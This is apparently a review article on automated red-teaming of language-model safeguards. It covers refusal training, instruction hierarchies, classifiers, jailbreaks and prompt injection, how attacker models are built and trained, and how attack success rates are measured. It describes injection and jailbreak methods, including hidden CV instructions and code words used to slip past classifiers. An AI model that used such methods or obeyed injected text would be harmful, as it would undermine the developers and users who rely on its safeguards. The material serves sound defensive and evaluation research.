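# Automated red-teaming for measuring and training the robustness of language model safeguards

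## Safeguards, attacks and the two uses of automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming is the use of programs, mainly other language models, to attack a language model's safeguards. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that run on these models. A safeguard is anything, trained into the model or placed around it, that is meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or obeying malicious instructions. Developers attack their own safeguards to measure how well they hold and to produce attacks for training better ones. The same tools are used for both purposes, but a tool that works well for one may work badly for the other.

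### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers build trained refusal into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Trained refusal can fail on sufficiently unusual inputs, and Anthropic lists very long prompts and erratic capitalisation among those that have defeated it.

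Another safeguard ranks instructions by who gave them. A model receives text from the company that made it, the developer that built an application on it, the user, and any web pages or files it opens. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) traced a family of attacks to the fact that models often gave all this text the same priority. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, and they trained a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything from a third party. OpenAI now uses four ranks, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and tool. "Tool" covers search results, files and other material that the model fetches.

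OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away answers, but a user pastes in a quadratic equation and begs for just the answer. The model should offer a first step instead, because the developer outranks the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into an exact rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th party, counting down from the most trusted. Then

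$$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i \ \text{ if that intersection is not empty, and } \ B_i = B_{i-1} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the tutor's case, the developer's instruction allows only responses that withhold the solution, but the user demands the solution. No response can satisfy both, so the model should disregard the user's demand. Had the user asked for help in Spanish, the model should have complied by giving hints in Spanish, which would satisfy both the instruction and the request. The rule describes what the developer wants, and training only brings the model closer to it.

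Classifiers are detectors, separate from the model, that screen its inputs and outputs and block what they flag. To build theirs, Anthropic's researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content (recipes for mustard are permitted, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not), had Claude generate many example requests and replies for each kind, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Attackers later found ways around the design, for instance by getting the model to use innocent code words so that its reply looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that evaluates the reply together with the request. To save compute, a lightweight detector first screens all traffic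 by checking the model's internal activity, and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

All of these safeguards can also over-refuse, which means refusing or blocking legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless, so attack success rates should be read together with refusal rates on legitimate requests. Alongside the drop in attack success from 86% to 4.4%, Anthropic measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary traffic, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained model sometimes ignored or refused benign requests.

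### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. As a harmless example, a pupil might get the final answer from a model acting as a maths tutor by posing as a teacher who needs to check an answer key. Guo and colleagues use a similar contest as a test. The tutor's instructions contain a secret answer, which the user tries to extract. The tutor fails if it reveals the answer, but not if it only gives hints.

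A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction its source had no authority to give. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, imagines a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Security researchers call this an indirect injection because the instruction is in material the model reads for someone else. In a direct injection, the user types the overriding instruction.

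The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. The practical difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. Wallace and colleagues add that jailbreaks target the safety behaviour trained into a model, and often contradict no earlier instruction, whereas injections target the application built around the model. The two categories can overlap. If a developer writes a safety policy into the system message, a jailbreak also becomes a conflict between the developer's instructions and the user's, and the pupil who persuades the tutor to relent could be classed as either.

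Injections are hard to prevent because language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with a notation that keeps commands and data apart. David C argues that no such fix may exist for language models, because they only predict the next piece of a text. If he is right, training a model to respect the ranking makes injections less likely to succeed but can't rule them out, so it is useful to measure how often they still succeed.

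### The parts of an automated red-team

Every automated red-team has a goal, an attacker, a target, a judge and a score. An invented attempt shows how they fit together.

A publisher runs a chatbot that discusses its detective novels, and the developer's instruction forbids it to reveal the murderer. The goal is a reply that names the murderer in one particular book. The attacker, a second language model, receives this goal and writes a message posing as a reader who has finished the book and wants to settle an argument about the last chapter. The target is the deployed chatbot, which consists of the model, its instruction and any classifiers around it. It replies that the reader was right to suspect Dr Hale, who is the murderer. The judge, here a few lines of code that search the reply for the murderer's name, finds it and returns 1. The score is calculated from many such verdicts. If the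 red-team makes one attempt at each of 200 goals and the judge returns 1 for 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%.

The number depends on the choice made for each part. A more inventive attacker would raise the 15% without any change in the chatbot. The judge would also return 1 for a reply that refused to say whether Dr Hale was guilty, because the reply contains the name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which is what an expert would decide after applying the policy with care. The judge is an affordable but often poor substitute for that decision.

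A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources it has. In the publisher's case, it would also specify whether the attacker may try again after a refusal. Guo and colleagues allow this. Their attacker proposes a message, a tool runs it against the target and returns the judge's verdict, and the attacker revises the message until it stops or runs out of tool calls. The judge is a small program for each task, and they left out requests for harmful content because no program can grade those objectively.

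### From hand-written attacks to generated ones

Before red-teaming was automated, people wrote the attacks. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within 16 hours, after users provoked it into racist and sexually charged posts. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Researchers then began paying people to find such oversights in advance. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model, try to make it behave badly, and rate their own success from 0 to 4. They collected 38,961 attacks, but about 80% came from some 50 workers, so the collection largely reflects the ideas of a few dozen people.

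Some months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had used a language model to write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the attacker was Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was the same model set up as a chatbot. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher, which they had trained to recognise offensive replies using hostile conversations written by people.

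In the simplest version of the attack, the researchers gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, let it continue, and collected half a million distinct questions. The judge classed 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or 18,444 in all. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves rude, compared with 36% in the human-written set. The generated questions also exposed different weaknesses from the human-written ones. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-written conversations. One recurring joke about dyslexic people occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text.

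Perez and colleagues then made the attacker stronger by showing it earlier questions that had worked, training it on those questions, and finally using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward. The reward here was an offensive reply. Because such an attacker might end up repeating one successful question, they added a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. With the penalty at its weakest, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had come to rely mostly on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which tended to draw offensive replies.

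### Examples, measurements and training data

Ganguli and colleagues set out to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. Red-teaming can serve these aims by producing, respectively, an example that proves a flaw exists, a measurement of how often a safeguard fails, and training data.

An example is the easiest of the three to get right. One transcript in which the chatbot names the murderer refutes the claim that it never will, however strange the attack was and however many attempts came before it. A person can also read the transcript and correct the judge. But an example provides little information. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, observe that academic red-teaming often stops at the first success, while practitioners in industry assume that some attack will succeed and need to know which attacks are likely and how much damage they would do.

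Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which has no definite value until someone fixes the range of goals, the criterion of success and the conditions of attack. With the same chatbot and judge, DeepMind measured a failure rate of 3.7% or above 40%, depending on the attacker. Neither figure is wrong, because they estimate different probabilities. The lower one estimates how often the chatbot offends in bland conversation, and the higher one how often it offends someone who has already found a weakness and keeps exploiting it.

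The stronger attacker was much better at finding failures, but its success rate is much harder to interpret. About 78% of its questions mentioned invisibility. If a developer had taught the chatbot to handle only that topic perfectly, the success rate of the same questions would have fallen from over 40% to 22% or less, with every other weakness still in place. Optimising an attacker for success pushes it towards whatever already works, so the resulting rate mostly reflects how the chatbot handles that one kind of question.

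A low score has the opposite weakness, because it applies only to the attacks and attackers that were tested. Perez and colleagues write that when no test case fails, there is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Cunningham and colleagues saw this limit with an intermediate version of their classifiers. Participants in a bounty programme sent that version 569,000 queries, and no single jailbreak got answers to all the target questions in the detail that an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

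Attacks used as training data must be plentiful and varied, and each needs a signal of what the right response would have been. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces an attacker that the company now uses in training its production models, says that human exercises yield valuable examples but not the volume or diversity that training requires. Variety matters because thousands of questions about invisibility would mainly teach a model about invisibility. Besides training on failures, Perez and colleagues suggest blocking phrases that recur in bad replies, deleting the offending text from the training corpus, and adding an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's instructions.

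Developers mostly want the measurement, which they use to decide whether a model is fit to release and whether the last round of training helped. Of the things an attack tool can produce, a sound measurement is the least likely to come about without deliberate design, because the developer picks the attacker, the goals and the judge, and often trains the safeguard on attacks from the same source. A falling attack score may then mean that the safeguard has improved, or only that it has adapted to one attacker. Robustness is how well a safeguard holds against attackers its developer did not choose. Anyone who runs these tests therefore needs to know when attacking their own model measures robustness.

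## How attacks are generated automatically

Most automated attackers run the same loop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps: propose candidate attacks, score them against the target, select the best, and update the search before proposing more. Against the publisher's chatbot, an attacker might send ten messages, keep the two whose replies revealed the most about the murderer, and write the next ten as variations on those two.

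The loop makes progress only if the scores differ. Most early attempts against a well-defended model fail, and when all ten messages fail equally, the attacker has no basis for choosing among them. A graded score, such as a classifier's confidence that the reply is harmful, therefore guides a search better than a pass or fail.

How an attack can be generated also depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. With less access, an attacker may see only the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or only the finished reply. Outsiders usually see only the reply, while developers testing their own model can choose any of these levels.

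### From stored probes to trained attackers

The simplest tools don't update their attacks. garak, a free scanner developed by NVIDIA, sends a system prompts designed to make it fail and runs a detector over each response. Some of its probes adapt to the target, and others replay fixed texts. Replaying only requires sending text and reading replies, so it works on a finished application as well as on a bare model. It is also cheap, and Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends the scanner to teams that want to test a chatbot on hardware they already own. However, replaying can only find weaknesses that someone has already written a probe for.

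Gradient search needs white-box access. It treats the attack as a string of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a forbidden reply more likely, then tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, the best-known method of this kind, optimises a string of 20 tokens in 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* that the search starts again for every new request.

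The strings that gradient attacks produce usually look like gibberish, so filters that flag improbable text commonly block them. Evidence on whether these strings work on other models is mixed. The survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes promising transfer to closed models, while Lee and colleagues cite work in which strings optimised against one model failed on others. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that edit readable text.

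Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, uses a language model to rewrite the promising ones, and discards the weakest. Tree search branches each attack into several revisions and prunes the branches that score badly. Both can work using only the target's replies, but each candidate requires a query to the target as well as calls to the editing model and the judge. They also miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in their competition, which drew more than 500 people, collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with a large group, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

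A method that takes even less compute is to prompt a language model to write an attack, show it the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and ask it to revise. This needs no training, and one such method, PAIR, is designed to succeed within about twenty queries. Purpura and colleagues note that these attackers typically refine a single message instead of building up to their goal over a conversation, so they can miss failures that appear only after several turns. Newer tools automate such conversations. The attacking model may also refuse to write attacks because its developer trained it to avoid harmful requests.

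Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's own parameters to make successful attacks more likely. This too can work from replies alone, but most of the computation happens up front, during training. Lee and colleagues needed more than five days and about 78 GB of GPU memory to train a basic version against Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta. Once trained, an attacker can write thousands of new attacks without a fresh search for each, but they may all be nearly identical.

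### Why reward maximisation destroys variety

Lee and colleagues trained a basic reinforcement-learning attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The attacker ended up writing almost identical prompts, 98% of which got a toxic reply. When the researchers tried these prompts on ten other models, the success rate was zero on nine and 91% on the tenth.

Such prompts also make poor training data. Lee and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse prompts from different attackers. The copy trained on a varied and effective set best resisted unseen prompts from the other reinforcement-learning attackers. None of the other copies could withstand the varied set.

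The collapse follows from the objective. If an attacker writes attack $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the attack earns reward $R(x)$, its expected reward is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,R(x).$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Suppose only three attacks exist, A, B and C, and they succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. An attacker that uses each equally often averages 60%, while one that always uses A averages 90%. B may expose a weakness that A doesn't, but using B lowers the average. Developers often penalize the attacker for moving away from its starting point, as Perez and colleagues did, but if the penalty is weak, the attacker can still repeat the same attack.

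Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the process in three training runs, each with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender that was also learning. For each harmful request, the attacker wrote 16 attacks, and each success earned 1 and each failure 0. Training then compared each attack with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

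where $r_i$ is the attack's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes attacks with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Four successes that share one trick count exactly as much as four that use different ones.

After 24 updates, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58–81% of requests, compared with 0–4% at the start. To measure variety, Tava converted attacks on the same request into vectors that represent their meaning and averaged the distances between them. By the end, this average distance was 60–64% of the untrained attacker's. Some of the drop may be because the attacks grew longer, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. After adjusting for length, the figure was 67–72%. Attacks that framed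 the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three rounds of training and 63% in the last three.

An attacker's attacks can become less varied during training even when the defender doesn't adapt. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava froze the defender to test whether attacks narrow because the defender closes them off one after another until only a few still work. The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen defender, retaining 50% of its original spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the defender kept learning. After 24 updates the two figures were close, at 52% and 55%. Each condition was run only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

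A small advantage for one kind of attack seems to be enough to start the attacker's collapse onto it. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 14 percentage points more often than others, and each update made the attacker more likely to repeat what had worked. Near the end of the runs with the frozen and the learning defender, at least 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, compared with about 60% for the most common opening. The attacker had largely abandoned methods that still worked and that a defender could have learned from. The wording after the opening stayed varied, so a check for repeated phrases might not have revealed the collapse.

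### Rewarding variety

The most direct remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones, but it is hard to calibrate. When Lee and colleagues tested one such method on Gemma-2b-it, it produced varied prompts, but none worked. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses based on past attacks can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. An attacker can also earn the bonus simply by padding the same attack with irrelevant text.

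In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate a long, varied list of goals before training the attacker. Each goal had its own test of success. For prompt injections, a goal could be harmless, such as making the target mention that the user has won a car. The attacker's reward was the probability a second model assigned to "yes" on a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, such as whether it mentioned winning a car. A general-purpose judge could not replace these tests, because a reply about winning a car is wrong only if the user asked for something else.

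Different goals still allow the attacker to reuse one style, so Beutel and colleagues gave it several attempts at each goal and rewarded attempts that differed from the previous ones. To compare style and not subject, they represented each attack as a vector and removed the part that reflected its goal. The full reward was a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{style}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

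$R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal, $R_{\text{style}}$ rewards later attempts for a new style, and $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages padding. Because the terms multiply, an attacker can't make up for a failed attack by making it unusual.

They compared the methods on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On their measure of variety, zero means that all attacks are alike.

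| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With a novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals and style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last row looks like a good compromise only if success is judged by a general classifier of unsafe text, which produced the 79% figure. Just 3% of the same attacks achieved the specific goal they were given. The training reward averaged the general classifier's score with a test specific to each goal, and the attacker mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. For injections, the goal-specific test was the only measure of success, so the attacker could not take this shortcut. The full method succeeded 35% of the time on injections, compared with 2% for a prompted attacker. Results varied considerably between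 training runs.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed the objective itself. They trained the attacker to use every attack with a probability that depends on its reward:

$$p(x) \propto R(x)^{1/b}.$$

The number $b$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the attacker favours its best attacks. For the three attacks that succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the formula gives these shares:

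| Objective | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | 50% | 33% | 17% | 70% |
| $b = 0.5$ | 64% | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| $b = 0.1$ | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% | 89% |
| Maximise reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

With $b = 1$, the developer sees B and C regularly, but average success falls by 20 points. A high temperature works less well for real attackers, which choose from a vast number of possible texts, almost all of them useless. If the example also included a million attacks with a reward of 0.01 each, their combined weight at $b = 1$ would be 10,000, against 1.8 for A, B and C together, and the attacker would almost never write anything that works. Lowering $b$ to 0.1 would practically eliminate the useless attacks, but it would nearly eliminate B and C too.

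Lee and colleagues ran into this trade-off. They also included a factor for how natural the prompt reads, with its own temperature, which made the trade-off harder to balance. To address this, they saved every prompt from training that passed a threshold for both toxicity and naturalness, then retrained the original model on the saved prompts with equal weight. Against Gemma-2b-it, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%. The prompts also worked on all ten other models, at rates from 23% to 77%. The first stage took nearly 42 hours, and retraining took about two.

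*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage method to newer small models. The attacker's success rate rose from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. A Turkish-language version produced attacks that were more alike than the English ones and lost much more of their success against a larger target. Changing the judge used in training affected both the success rate and the variety of the attacks.

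The method has weaknesses of its own. To turn rewards into probabilities, training has to estimate $Z$, the sum of $R(x)^{1/b}$ over all possible texts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the instability to this estimate and say that noisy rewards can bring back the very collapse that the method should prevent. Their alternative compares attacks in pairs. Since

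$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)} = \left(\frac{R(x)}{R(y)}\right)^{1/b},$$

$Z$ cancels out. An added term is meant to stop the attacker from settling on gibberish. *DiveR-CT* also objects that proportional sampling gives an attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack it has never tried. The formula sets how often to use an attack whose reward is known, but the attacker must find the attack first.

### A general-purpose red-team model

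Most trained attackers pursue one broad kind of harm, usually one that an existing content classifier can detect. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) aimed to train an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, even one for which no reliable judge existed during training.

For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, general ways to disguise the request, and yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-8B), combined these into an attack. A judging model then answered the questions about the target's reply. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and output with no usable attack −0.2. The researchers trained on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive language, and held back six that mostly involved code, such as writing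 malware or importing software packages that don't exist. They used garak's detectors only to judge attacks on the six held-back goals.

On new prompts for the 15 training goals, the attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On the unseen goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training, so the gain from training fell from 51 points to about 8. Harder goals or a different judge may explain part of the attacker's lower success rate on the unseen goals, but the untrained model's rate fell only 13 points under the same change. Much of what the attacker learned seems to have been specific to its training goals.

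Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the unseen goals. However, the version that reached 29% had scored higher on the researchers' selection test, which used only training goals, so a developer relying on that test to pick an attacker would have picked the weaker one. On some unseen goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded, because the generated prompts no longer matched what the detector checked for.

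Training took about 15 hours per pass through the data on two machines with eight high-end GPUs each, and the selected version needed three passes. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than the trained model's. A diversity bonus improved both variety and success on unseen goals in one configuration, but it made training collapse in the configuration that had otherwise worked best. All of these results come from single runs.

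### Attacks that a real adversary could place

An attack should count only if a real adversary could have put it in the same place. A dishonest applicant to the recruiter whose model scores CVs controls one CV, so an automated attacker that succeeds by rewriting the recruiter's instructions has done something no applicant could do. An attacker in training will exploit any gap in this rule, because an impossible attack earns the same reward as a real one. Beutel and colleagues enforced the rule by inserting their injections only into web pages or the results of software calls, leaving the user's request unchanged. They trained the attacker on web pages and tested it on software calls, so it could not succeed merely by learning the format of a web page.

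Beutel and colleagues penalised long attacks, partly because ordinary people are more likely to stumble on short, simple ones. Lee and colleagues favoured natural prompts because simple filters catch strange ones. Both choices are sensible for finding likely failures. But an applicant can paste a meaningless string into a CV as easily as a sentence, so a test that excludes such strings provides little evidence about an adversary willing to use them.

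When Nasr and colleagues attacked systems guarded by detectors, they gave their search the detector's confidence score, which a real service might never reveal. They defend such generous assumptions about what the attacker knows as standard practice in security, where a defence should hold even if the adversary knows how it works. An outsider might not be able to discover an attack found this way, but it is still valid if an outsider could send it, because anyone who obtains the text can use it without the score.

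## What an attack success rate estimates

If a red team achieves 30 of 200 goals against a publisher's chatbot, the attack success rate in that test is 15%. The publisher wants to use that result to judge, for example, whether the chatbot is safer than last month's version or a competitor's, which are claims about attacks nobody has run yet. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this step to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one survive three years, the two percentages matter as estimates of what will happen to future patients. The comparison would be worthless if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, however many patients they enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw.

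### The threat model as a definition

Chouldechova and colleagues turn the threat model into a formula. It has a success criterion $s$, which returns 1 for a response the developer wants to prevent and 0 otherwise, a distribution $D$, which sets how often attackers pursue each goal, and conditions $C$ on the attacker. For an attacker with one attempt per goal, the attack success probability is then

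$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim D}\big[\,s(\text{response to an attack with goal } g) = 1\,\big].$$

For the chatbot, $s$ might be 1 when a reply reveals the murderer. $D$ might weight novels equally or by how often readers ask about them. $C$ might allow ten messages from an anonymous account.

In practice, testers use a judge in place of the criterion, a list of goals in place of the distribution, and one attack program in place of everyone who might attack under those conditions. They also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result. In most published rates, a goal counts as achieved if any attempt worked, so an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

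Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if they meet two requirements. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must actually measure its own probability. A larger sample doesn't correct a failure to meet either requirement. A precise definition also isn't necessarily a sensible one. In their example, unsafe behaviour is defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which a program could measure perfectly.

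### From one attempt to many

Suppose a single attempt at some goal succeeds with probability $p$, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. But it applies to a single goal, and a benchmark averages over many. Three invented models illustrate how much models with the same average one-shot rate can differ.

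| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| A tenth of goals succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of goals always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate, an even spread across goals gives the highest success within $K$ attempts, and an all-or-nothing split gives the lowest. Repeated attempts help an attacker only on goals where the outcome is uncertain. The model in the bottom row is also the easiest to repair, because a developer who tries each goal once will find every weakness on the list.

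Comparing one method's success over many attempts with another's success on a single attempt can make the first look far better. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak, which varies the settings for sampling a model's replies, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the gradient search GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang's method drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG optimised its string for 500 steps and then got a single reply. If a single attempt at a goal succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore can't show which method is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produced during optimisation.

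They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 replies per goal from two Llama 2 models under each setting. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the rate of success within 49 attempts rose with the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from near zero to slightly higher, and even a small chance can produce a success over 49 attempts. The higher scores therefore came mostly from combining random replies with many attempts.

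Simply repeating a harmful question can rival elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline of asking each harmful question once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded for 31% of questions. Chouldechova and colleagues then asked the same 160 questions 50 times each, at a very high temperature and with no jailbreak, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should show that it succeeds more often than asking the plain question the same number of times.

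Repeated attempts can also succeed without a high temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at the default temperature of Ollama, a tool for running models. With one attempt per request, none succeeded according to any of three judges. With 100 attempts per request, 50%, 80% or 100% of the requests succeeded at least once, depending on the judge, and an informal reading of the replies put the share at about 42%. Even by the lowest of these figures, a refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence that the model will refuse all 100.

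### Which goals belong in the test

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 questions to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten for each of 16 categories. When asked once without a jailbreak, the questions had an attack success rate of 31–52%, depending on the model, and 80–94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the questions were harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid a model to answer. The adult-content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They judged that answering one of the ten questions on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many questions asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden,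 such as draft campaign materials, and a model can answer yes without doing it. A high score on these questions therefore can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban.

Comparing attack success rates across categories is risky even when every question is a real violation. One category's questions may be much harder than another's, and the rates would then differ even if the model guarded both topics equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when each category's questions reflect what people ask a deployed system.

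The safety organisation FAR.AI chose its goals more carefully. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft 180 technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks, then had two experts rate each one. They assessed whether the request made technical sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could rephrase it innocently without changing its content. This last check removes requests that are harmful only because of the motive they state, since an attacker can leave the motive out. For chemistry and explosives, where the experts disagreed most, the researchers also confirmed that the models recognised almost every request as harmful and did not comply with it when there was no jailbreak.

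Even a carefully selected list of valid test items isn't a random sample of what attackers will ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a failure rate measured on one set of prompts places no limit on the rate in deployment unless something links the two. A model might fail only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but common in use. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the user queries. Because the user queries were mostly ordinary, the gap doesn't show that the collections misrepresent what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether they do.

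### Sampling error and the meaning of zero

Even with well-chosen goals, chance affects the result. If the publisher's 200 goals are a random sample, the standard error of the 15% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.025,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10–20%. A fall to 11% next month could easily be luck. Small differences between rare failures take far more data. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used collections, have 400 and 520.

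The standard-error formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. The remedy is to find the largest success rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. With $n$ independent attempts, that rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For zero successes in 100 attempts, it gives an upper bound of about 3%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports 3.6%, the upper end of a two-sided interval.

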